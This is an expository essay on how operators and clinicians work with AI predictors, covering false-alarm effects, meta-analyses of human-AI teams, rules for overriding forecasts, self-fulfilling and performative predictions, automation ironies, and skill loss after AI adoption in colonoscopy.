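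People also disregard correct warnings because earlier ones were false. In research on alarms, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent, a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had people fly simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Their model links false alarms to lower compliance and misses to lower reliance.

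Each reaction makes sense up to a point. A false alarm is a reason to doubt the system's next warning, and a miss is a reason to doubt its silence, but neither is a reason to doubt both.

Another explanation was that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, or that they damage trust more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with 68 people who monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid. The aid was prone either to false alarms or to misses, and the researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with both, but people complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions and relied more on the one that tended to give false alarms. A questionnaire about trust therefore won't show whether operators have begun to ignore warnings or to check for themselves when the aid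 is silent.

Operators are especially likely to start ignoring warnings when faults are rare, because most warnings are then false even if the predictor has 99% sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a predictor warns of 99% of pump faults, but operators, tired of false alarms, act on a random half of its warnings. They deal with about 50% of the faults. If a less sensitive predictor warned of 80% of faults, but gave few enough false alarms that operators acted on 95% of its warnings, they would deal with 76%. Lowering the alarm threshold to detect more faults can therefore reduce the number that operators deal with.

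When most warnings are false and each response means shutting down a pump, ignoring some warnings may be cheaper than responding to them all, so operators who do this aren't necessarily careless. Operators can also misjudge how many warnings are false, because a fault they prevent looks just like a false alarm afterwards.

### When human and AI together do worse than one alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures a gap in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

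People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. People in control rooms and clinics mostly use predictors for this kind of task. On creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, combinations gained 0.19, but with only 34 results the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

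Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

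The disagreement calculation gives a rough check on this. If the errors were independent, only the person or only the AI would have been right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, participants must have sided with the right one in about 60% of those cases, while always following the AI would have been correct in 69% of them. For the birds, only one of the two would have been right in about 36% of cases, and participants picked the right one in 86% of those, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. So the bird group did more than trust themselves by default, and could apparently tell when the AI was wrong. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance on their own, so they had almost no basis for telling when the AI was wrong.

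As predictors improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, with a person making the final decision about something the machine does better. Researchers have put great effort into explanations and stated confidence, but neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with just four results it could easily be due to chance.

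Results varied widely around the average. About 98% of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, and task type and relative skill explained only some of it. The participants ranged from doctors to people recruited online, and the tasks were ones that researchers found convenient to study. The analysis excluded any task that a person or an AI could not attempt alone. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much a particular plant would lose by letting its operators overrule a particular predictor.

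### Who should have the last word

The best reason to let operators overrule a predictor is that they may have information it lacks. The sales managers improved their forecasts most when they made large changes, probably because they knew about something specific. An operator may know that a colleague switched off a pump on purpose, or have smelled burning insulation that no sensor records. Someone who knows something like this can be right even when a very accurate predictor disagrees.

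The evidence needed to overrule a predictor also depends on operating conditions. In the previous section's example, the predictor was right 99.5% of the time at steady full power and 80% of the time during start-up and shutdown. An operator who is right 80% of the time everywhere needs extra evidence of about 50 to 1 to overrule it at full power. During start-up the two are equally accurate, so any further evidence should decide between them. A plant that judged overrides by the predictor's average accuracy would discourage them during start-up and shutdown, when they were most likely to be right.

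Accountability is a separate reason to let people override AI, because it doesn't depend on who is more accurate. It makes little sense to hold operators responsible for decisions they couldn't refuse. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In those settings, the relevant comparison is with a person working alone, and people did better with AI than without it. Steyvers and Kumar add that people are needed to judge whether a decision is acceptable and fair, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

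However, there is also evidence that people who are free to overrule good predictions do so too often. One compromise is to let them change a forecast only a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report three studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and conclude that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This can be worthwhile even if every change makes the forecast worse. In the first of the 2015 studies, when money was at stake, the model's forecasts were off by 22.1 percentile points on average and people's by 26.6. If people could move the model's forecasts by at most two points, the average error could not exceed 24.1, which is still lower than the error of people's own forecasts.

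However, small changes often did harm in the sales data, while large ones did the most good, so a limit on size would allow the small changes and block the most useful ones. Such a limit also has no obvious equivalent in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to shut down a pump. Asking for evidence would work better in both cases. An operator could overrule the predictor completely, but only after naming something it had not taken into account, such as the log entry about the sensor.

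Such a rule could reasonably be looser for overrides that err on the side of caution. If the predictor says the pump is safe and the operator thinks it will fail, the operator is probably wrong, but a needless shutdown may do far less harm than losing the pump. In the 95% example, if failures are about as common as non-failures, shutting down is the better choice whenever losing the pump would be more than 4.75 times as harmful as a needless shutdown. Where failures are rarer, this threshold rises in proportion. The same reasoning doesn't justify running a pump that the predictor expects to fail, so an operator who wants to do that should need the stronger evidence.

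## How acting on a forecast changes the outcome and hides its errors

Operators judge a predictor partly by how its earlier forecasts turned out. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, feedback after each answer taught people to discount an overconfident AI, and their actions could not change which answers were right. But an operator who receives a pump-failure forecast usually acts on it, which affects whether the pump fails. The plant's records then show the combined result of the forecast and the response, and an operator who uses them to measure the predictor's accuracy will misjudge *r*.

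It is uncertain how closely people follow such a record. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents assessed suggested diagnoses for written cases. A run of correct suggestions did not make them more likely to accept wrong ones afterwards. But they could check each suggestion against the case description, so they needed a track record less than an operator who can't easily check a forecast.

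### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a predictor gives 100 warnings of pump failure, and 90 of them would come true if nobody intervened. The operator acts on all 100, and the repairs prevent 90% of the failures. Only 9 pumps fail, so a predictor that was right 90 times looks right 9 times. This is a self-defeating prediction. In general:

share of warnings that appear true = *q* × (1 − *a* × *e*)

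Here *q* is the share of warnings that would come true without action, *a* is the share the operator acts on, and *e* is the share of failures that action prevents. If repairs prevented 99% of failures instead of 90%, fewer than 1% of the warnings would appear true.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in hospitals. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays safe, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

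An operator who believes the apparent figure of 9% may start ignoring warnings. Suppose a repair costs a fifth as much as a failure. If 90% of warnings are true, each repair prevents an average loss of 81% of the cost of a failure, so it is worthwhile. If only 9% were true, each repair would prevent a loss of about 8%, and the operator would do better to leave the pump alone. An operator who therefore ignores the next 100 warnings sees 90 pumps fail, 81 more than if the crew had repaired them all. The predictor now looks excellent, so the operator resumes acting on its warnings, and they begin to look false again.

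Balcarcel and colleagues expect apparent overestimates of risk to undermine clinicians' trust, but they infer this from the mechanism and did not measure trust. Maintenance crews have an advantage over doctors because they can open the pump and inspect the bearing. Serious wear would suggest that the warning was justified even though the pump never failed.

Retraining a model on the new records can build the same mistake into its forecasts. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) notes that maintenance censors later failures, meaning the record doesn't show when the pump would have failed without the repair. According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), most maintenance datasets are heavily censored and contain few machines that ran until they failed. Treating each repair as a failure, or discarding the censored records, biases the estimates.

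Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for lifetimes that are only partly observed, can use the fact that a pump lasted at least until its repair. But its standard methods assume that pumps repaired early were no closer to failure than similar pumps left running. A good predictor flags the pumps closest to failure, so the analysis also has to account for the readings that led to each warning.

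### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction leads people to act in a way that makes it more likely to come true. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, although 40 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all of them and all 100 die, every prediction will look correct.

Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which retraining makes the error worse. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. Even if ECMO has improved since then, the hospital won't discover that the treatment could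 now save them.

Most of the evidence from real patients concerns doctors' prognoses rather than AI. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 people who were in a coma after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Experts who reviewed these deaths believed that 913 of these patients (64%) had had a chance of recovery. That chance may have been small, and nobody can check the experts' judgement, so the 913 prognoses weren't necessarily wrong.

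Evidence also suggests that some pessimistic prognoses are accurate. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes patients who stayed on life support despite poor prognostic findings. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries. This evidence is more direct than expert opinion because doctors could see what happened, but it applies to a cautious protocol that usually waited at least seven days. By contrast, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients survived and recovered well.

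*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose doctor and family withdraw treatment because his prognosis is poor. Their decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was mistaken, they can't learn from the error. King and Mertens note that a lucky guesser's luck eventually runs out, but a self-fulfilling predictor's record may never get worse.

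### Good discrimination with worse outcomes

Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital adopts it may not reveal that its use harms patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients as well as before, or better, while its use makes some of them worse off.

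In one example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only the patients most likely to do so, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

The table uses invented numbers for 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group but raises it from 20% to 40% in the second. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

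| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the AUC rises because the difference between the groups has grown.

The proof covers a deliberately simple case. Patients either receive a treatment or don't, the outcome is yes or no, and the model divides patients into two groups by a single feature. Before adopting the model, the hospital treated everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for the group with the better prognosis, the AUC will stay the same or rise. If the hospital treated everyone before, the group that loses treatment is harmed.

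In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies under which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that this can happen under realistic conditions, but not how often it does, because they used no patient data. Real treatment decisions also depend on more than one feature.

A model's AUC can fall because using the model helps patients. If doctors start treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, which lowers the AUC. A hospital that abandoned the model because its AUC fell would lose the benefit.

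Calibration changes too. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. A calibration check would detect this gap but not its cause. In the same simple setting, the researchers also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after adoption, using it has made no difference to outcomes, because either treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only where treatment had no effect.

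### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. Their examples include a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example of a self-defeating prediction, in which so many drivers take the route predicted to be fastest that it becomes congested.

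Let θ stand for a model, *D*(θ) for the data that result when people use it, and *L*(θ′, *D*(θ)) for the average error of model θ′ on those data. A model is performatively stable if:

*L*(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ *L*(θ′, *D*(θ)) for every alternative model θ′

In other words, no other model would predict better on the data that this one produces, so retraining doesn't change it.

For example, suppose that 12% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. Charging interest according to the predicted default rate, *p*, raises the actual default rate to 12% + 0.4*p*. If the bank first predicts 12%, then 16.8% default. It retrains the model to predict 16.8%, and 18.7% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 20%. The prediction is then right, and retraining no longer changes it, but 8 in every 100 borrowers default because of the higher interest.

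Stability doesn't account for this harm because it compares models only on data the current model has already influenced. Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces itself. But even an optimal model only makes defaults easier to predict, unless the measure of error also counts the harm they cause. Neither definition compares using a model with using none, a gap that *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) addresses.

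Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. It may not settle if operators follow a threshold. Suppose 90% of a group of pumps fail without repair and 9% fail with it, and operators repair any pump with a predicted failure risk above 50%. If the model predicts 90% for the group, operators repair the pumps and 9% fail. After retraining, the model predicts 9%, so operators stop the repairs and 90% fail. Whatever percentage the model predicts for these pumps, the operators' response makes it wrong.

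In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of feedback makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. But Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions, if necessary by choosing them partly at random. In the pump example, the forecaster could announce a risk just above 50% for a random half of the pumps and just below it for the rest. Operators would repair only the first group, and about 50 in every 100 of all pumps would fail. The forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated, but repairing every pump would have left only 9 failures per 100.

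*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) shows that an arbitrary prediction can become more accurate as people respond to it. Participants in an experiment could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1, and the second held $3 only if an "AI" had predicted that they would leave the first. The "AI" made the same prediction every time. Over five rounds with 201 people, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

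Ordinary learning could explain much of this rise. It came from the group the AI always predicted would take both boxes. Their second box was therefore always empty, which gave them good reason to take the first as well. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, so their trust didn't rise as its record improved. The experiment also involved predictions about people's own choices. Unlike a pump, borrowers and patients can change their behaviour in response to a prediction.

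### How expectation affects the reader

A forecast can also change how people interpret the evidence they later use to judge it. In experiments reported in *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, a suggested diagnosis changed which signs people reported in a patient's appearance and how they read ambiguous ones. Suggesting a competing diagnosis afterwards did not lead them to reinterpret the evidence.

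LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught students to make ten diagnoses from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They then showed the students new recordings with a suggested diagnosis that was either correct or a plausible alternative. The suggestion strongly influenced which features the students identified, even when they knew only three diagnoses were possible.

A suggestion can also lead people to consider fewer explanations, just as a wrong AI output can narrow their search. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, interns considered an average of 1.85 diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. Their accuracy did not differ significantly across the three conditions, but the experiment had only 39 interns and could easily have missed a modest effect.

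These experiments tested suggested diagnoses rather than AI forecasts in control rooms, but similar effects are plausible there. Suppose a crew opens a pump after a bearing warning and finds slight wear. Without the forecast, they might have called the wear normal, but now they record it as confirming the warning. The inspection then makes the predictor look more accurate than it is, when it should have corrected the operator's view of it. A technician who grades the bearing without knowing the forecast would give better feedback.

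Medical records can have the same problem. AI advice can change the diagnosis a doctor writes down, even though it doesn't change which disease the patient has. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) studies models that learn from such decisions, which may be wrong. If a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, the next model may learn it as the correct answer.

People may also prepare only for the predicted event. Maintenance staff who expect a pump's bearing to fail might order a new bearing and book a mechanic, then have no electrician available when the pump's motor fails. This is an inference from the diagnostic experiments, which measured what people saw and considered but not what they prepared for.

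### Recovering the missing feedback

To learn whether warnings were right, an organisation needs to know what happens when operators don't act on them. The simplest evidence comes from warnings they ignored, but these may differ from the ones they acted on.

Suppose a predictor warns that 100 large pumps and 100 small ones will fail. Without repairs, 90% of the large pumps and 60% of the small ones would fail, so 75% of the warnings are true. Operators repair 90 large pumps and 50 small ones. Of the 60 pumps left alone, 9 large and 30 small ones fail, which is 65%. This figure understates the predictor's accuracy because most of the unrepaired pumps are small.

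A method called inverse probability weighting corrects the imbalance. Only one in ten large pumps went unrepaired, so each counts ten times, while each unrepaired small pump counts twice:

(9 × 10 + 30 × 2) / 200 = 75%

The method fails if operators decided which pumps to repair based on unrecorded danger signs, such as a burning smell. It also fails if they repaired every pump, because that leaves no unrepaired pumps for comparison.

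Balcarcel and colleagues suggest using similar methods to predict the outcome under each possible treatment. For the pumps in the threshold example, the display could show a 90% chance of failure without repair and a 9% chance with it. Acting on the forecast would not make either figure wrong. Such estimates ideally come from randomised trials, because ordinary records rarely include everything that influenced a decision.

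Changes in practice make monitoring harder. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* ranks several situations by difficulty. The easiest is when a new treatment is introduced with the model and only patients with an alert receive it. In the hardest, other changes in care lead doctors to treat some patients who have no alert, so a fall in bad outcomes may have little to do with the model.

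Randomisation avoids relying on operators' choices. A plant could withhold ten randomly chosen warnings about cheap pumps with working backups. If 90% of warnings are true, about nine of these pumps will fail. If only 9% are true, the chance that five or more will fail is about one in a thousand. A trial this small can't measure the predictor's accuracy precisely, but it can show that successful repairs have made the predictor look much less accurate than it is.

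Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams both recommend cluster-randomised trials for medical models. Researchers randomly give some clinicians, units or hospitals access to the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients treated without it. This tests whether using the model helps, which is more important than whether its predictions come true. But such trials can take years, and the model or the usual treatment may have changed by the end.

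### When withholding action is unethical

It would be wrong to test a warning by leaving patients with suspected septic shock untreated, or by ignoring a pump whose failure could endanger people. A cluster trial is easier to justify because clinicians without the model still treat patients as they normally would, but it is ethical only while there is real doubt about whether access to the model helps. Where a trial would be unethical, researchers have to rely on past records and causal estimates, despite their weaknesses.

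Doctors can test a self-fulfilling prognosis by continuing treatment. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports professional advice to wait at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury before deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Waiting gives some patients time to prove the prognosis wrong, but it can also prolong suffering or go against a patient's wishes.

*Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a trial protocol for patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest, restricts when doctors may withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. They must wait for a formal prognosis, made at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. They may stop earlier if they learn that the patient had refused such care in advance or had another advanced illness that rules it out, or if irreversible failure of several organs makes continuing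 unethical.

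## Loss of skill and failure to take over

An operator who has stopped checking forecasts can resume at any time, but a forgotten skill takes longer to recover. Operators who have forgotten how to judge a pump without a forecast may not discover this until the predictor stops working. If a broken data link cuts off the pump predictor during a plant disturbance, for example, the operator has to read the vibration data unaided, decide which pump has a problem and bring a backup into service by hand, perhaps for the first time in years.

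### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

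Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, so they have to take unusual actions. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but automation has removed the easy, everyday control tasks that used to maintain their skill. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

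Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is well advanced. If a pump weakens and the controller opens a valve further to compensate, the flow stays normal until the valve can't open any more. The operator then takes over a plant in worse condition than it had appeared from the readings.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She links this to the importance of skill to the workers themselves, since skilled operators know they can take over. She argues from earlier research and examples like this one, and doesn't measure how much skill operators lost after a plant was automated.

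### Manual skill, diagnostic skill and awareness

Experienced operators can move a flow rate smoothly to a new level by hand with a few well-timed adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge thinks experienced operators can lose this manual skill after long periods of monitoring, because fine judgement of the timing and size of adjustments fades without use. They then have to wait to see what each adjustment does, and if the flow swings unexpectedly, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the process or their own control.

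This loss seems to take months or years, and may be smaller than Bainbridge feared. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them.

Diagnostic skill, the ability to work out what is wrong and what to do about it, held up less well. The same pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble when they had to keep track of their position without a map display or recognise that an instrument had failed. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis of research on unused skills, similarly found that performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Across all tasks, performance fell by about 1.4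 standard deviations after more than a year without use, which puts the average person below roughly 92% of the scores from before the break. Much of this research tested newly trained people, so operators with decades of experience may retain more skill.

Bainbridge argues that diagnostic knowledge is fragile because people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace that experience. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would never acquire. More than forty years later, Bye still treats it as an open question whether people at nuclear plants who have only ever monitored or reviewed will be able to intervene.

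Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator can lose it within a single shift. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. This observation of working practice, though not an experimental measurement, gives a rough idea of how long situation awareness takes to develop. Operators who have only been monitoring, and whose attention has faded, may have to develop it during the emergency.

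People may not realise that they have lost situation awareness. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness had very little relation to objective measures. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both answers could be accurate, because a driver with less to do can look around more at some times and stop paying attention at others.

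### The lumberjack effect

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a task the machine does. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when the machine does more of the work at one stage or takes on a later stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives the example of an alarm that identifies a specific problem, which has a higher degree than a general alarm but a lower one than an alarm that also recommends a response. A pump-failure forecast belongs to the analysis stage. Software that instructed the operator to shut the pump down would extend to choosing an action.

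In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. For every experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by results, with ties where a difference was not statistically significant. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which without ties is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

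A value of +1 means that scores rose with every increase in automation, and a value of −1 means that they fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

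More automation therefore tended to improve routine work but lead to worse results when the automation failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect because, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, taller trees fall harder.

The result for routine work is much better supported than the others. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of them clearly showed the expected decline. The awareness measure included omission and commission errors, so it doesn't measure only what participants knew. Because the method uses only ranks, a tau of −0.34 measures how consistently performance fell, but not by how much.

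The decline was much more consistent in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with an average tau of −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who still choose the action themselves stay better informed about the system. If so, a predictor that only forecasts pump failures should impair takeover less than one that also decides on the repair. But apparently only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the idea of a boundary between analysis and choice is promising but not established.

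Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few studies of professionals in complex workplaces were available at the time.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, manually in one condition and with three increasing degrees of automation in the others. A valve failed in each scenario.

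The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected changes in workload and in performance after the failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve had failed, not the automation. The procedure system kept working, and a working aid could easily help a crew find a stuck valve. A proper test would have switched the system off or made it recommend a wrong step. Similarly, a pump predictor has failed if it gives no warning of a pump failure, but not if it forecasts the failure correctly.

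They also objected to the awareness measure, because operators reported how important various plant readings were, not what the readings showed. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal operation with losses after a failure.

Another objection is that the study was small. Eight crews worked in every condition, so a comparison of two conditions had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the change within a crew. The study could easily have missed a smaller but still serious decline. The crews also met a valve fault in every scenario, so after the first one they were probably expecting another.

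The crews reported more problems with being "out of the loop" as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning should have given these ratings more weight. The ratings are relevant, but Endsley has evidence that people judge their own awareness badly, so the ratings are a poor substitute for measured performance.

The two nuclear researchers answered that they saw no logical reason to dismiss null results and suspected that any effect outside the laboratory was trivially small. Their doubts also came from a series of simulator studies going back to 1997, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) list in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, so laboratory results can't predict how people will perform in them.

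Rail signalling provides some evidence that automation can help operators during disruption. Balfe and Wilson, in *Impact of automation*, compared three levels of automation and found that the highest gave the most consistent performance, with lower workload in both normal and disrupted running. But the disruption affected the trains that the automation controls, so the experiment doesn't show how signallers would cope if the automation itself stopped.

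The disagreement is partly about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define it either too narrowly or too broadly, and use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. Their point is reasonable, since real automation often goes wrong because a sensor gives it bad data. But the crews in the 2020 experiment never had to manage without the procedure system, so the experiment didn't test whether they could take over and handle a plant fault just after losing that system. It is decent evidence that a working aid doesn't stop trained crews from handling such a fault.

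### Why takeover may fail more often as automation improves

Endsley uses the term "automation conundrum" for the problem that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know and to take over successfully. She bases this on three decades of research, and thinks AI makes the problem worse because people can't easily see what a learned model relies on or where its limits are.

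As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over. If the automation hands over control once every 1,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year takes over about every seven months. If it hands over control once every 10,000 hours, the gap grows to more than five years, long enough for diagnostic skill to fade badly without other practice.

Takeovers can also become less successful without any loss of skill. Suppose that nine in ten handovers are easy and one is hard. Operators succeed in 99% of the easy cases and 59% of the hard ones, for an average of 95%. Engineers then improve the automation so that it handles all the easy cases. The operators are as good as before, but their success rate drops to 59% because only hard cases are left. A falling success rate is therefore not enough to prove deskilling. To test for it, researchers would have to give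 operators the same cases before and after the change.

Accidents can become less frequent even when the success rate falls. In this example, failed takeovers fall from 0.50 to 0.41 per 10,000 hours. With one handover instead of ten, they would increase only if operators failed more than half the time. If skill also faded and the success rate on the hard case dropped to 40%, there would be 0.60 failed takeovers per 10,000 hours, more than before the improvement.

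Endsley's claim is about how likely a takeover is to succeed when one is needed, and it can be true even if the system as a whole becomes safer. She cites a review that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or direct the automation. These accidents show that the problem affects professionals outside the laboratory, but they can't show that takeovers became less likely to succeed, because the count excludes successful takeovers.

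### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from an AI predictor comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. Researchers judge the doctor's performance by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

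*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

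| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If it reflects worse searching, about 39 of the 648 patients had no adenoma found but would have had one found before.

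The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors were also busier, and hurried or tired doctors may find less. The centres recorded 1,382 examinations in the second period, about 74% more than in the first. Even with AI, the detection rate was lower than it had been before AI arrived, which would be surprising if doctors' dependence on the software were the only change.

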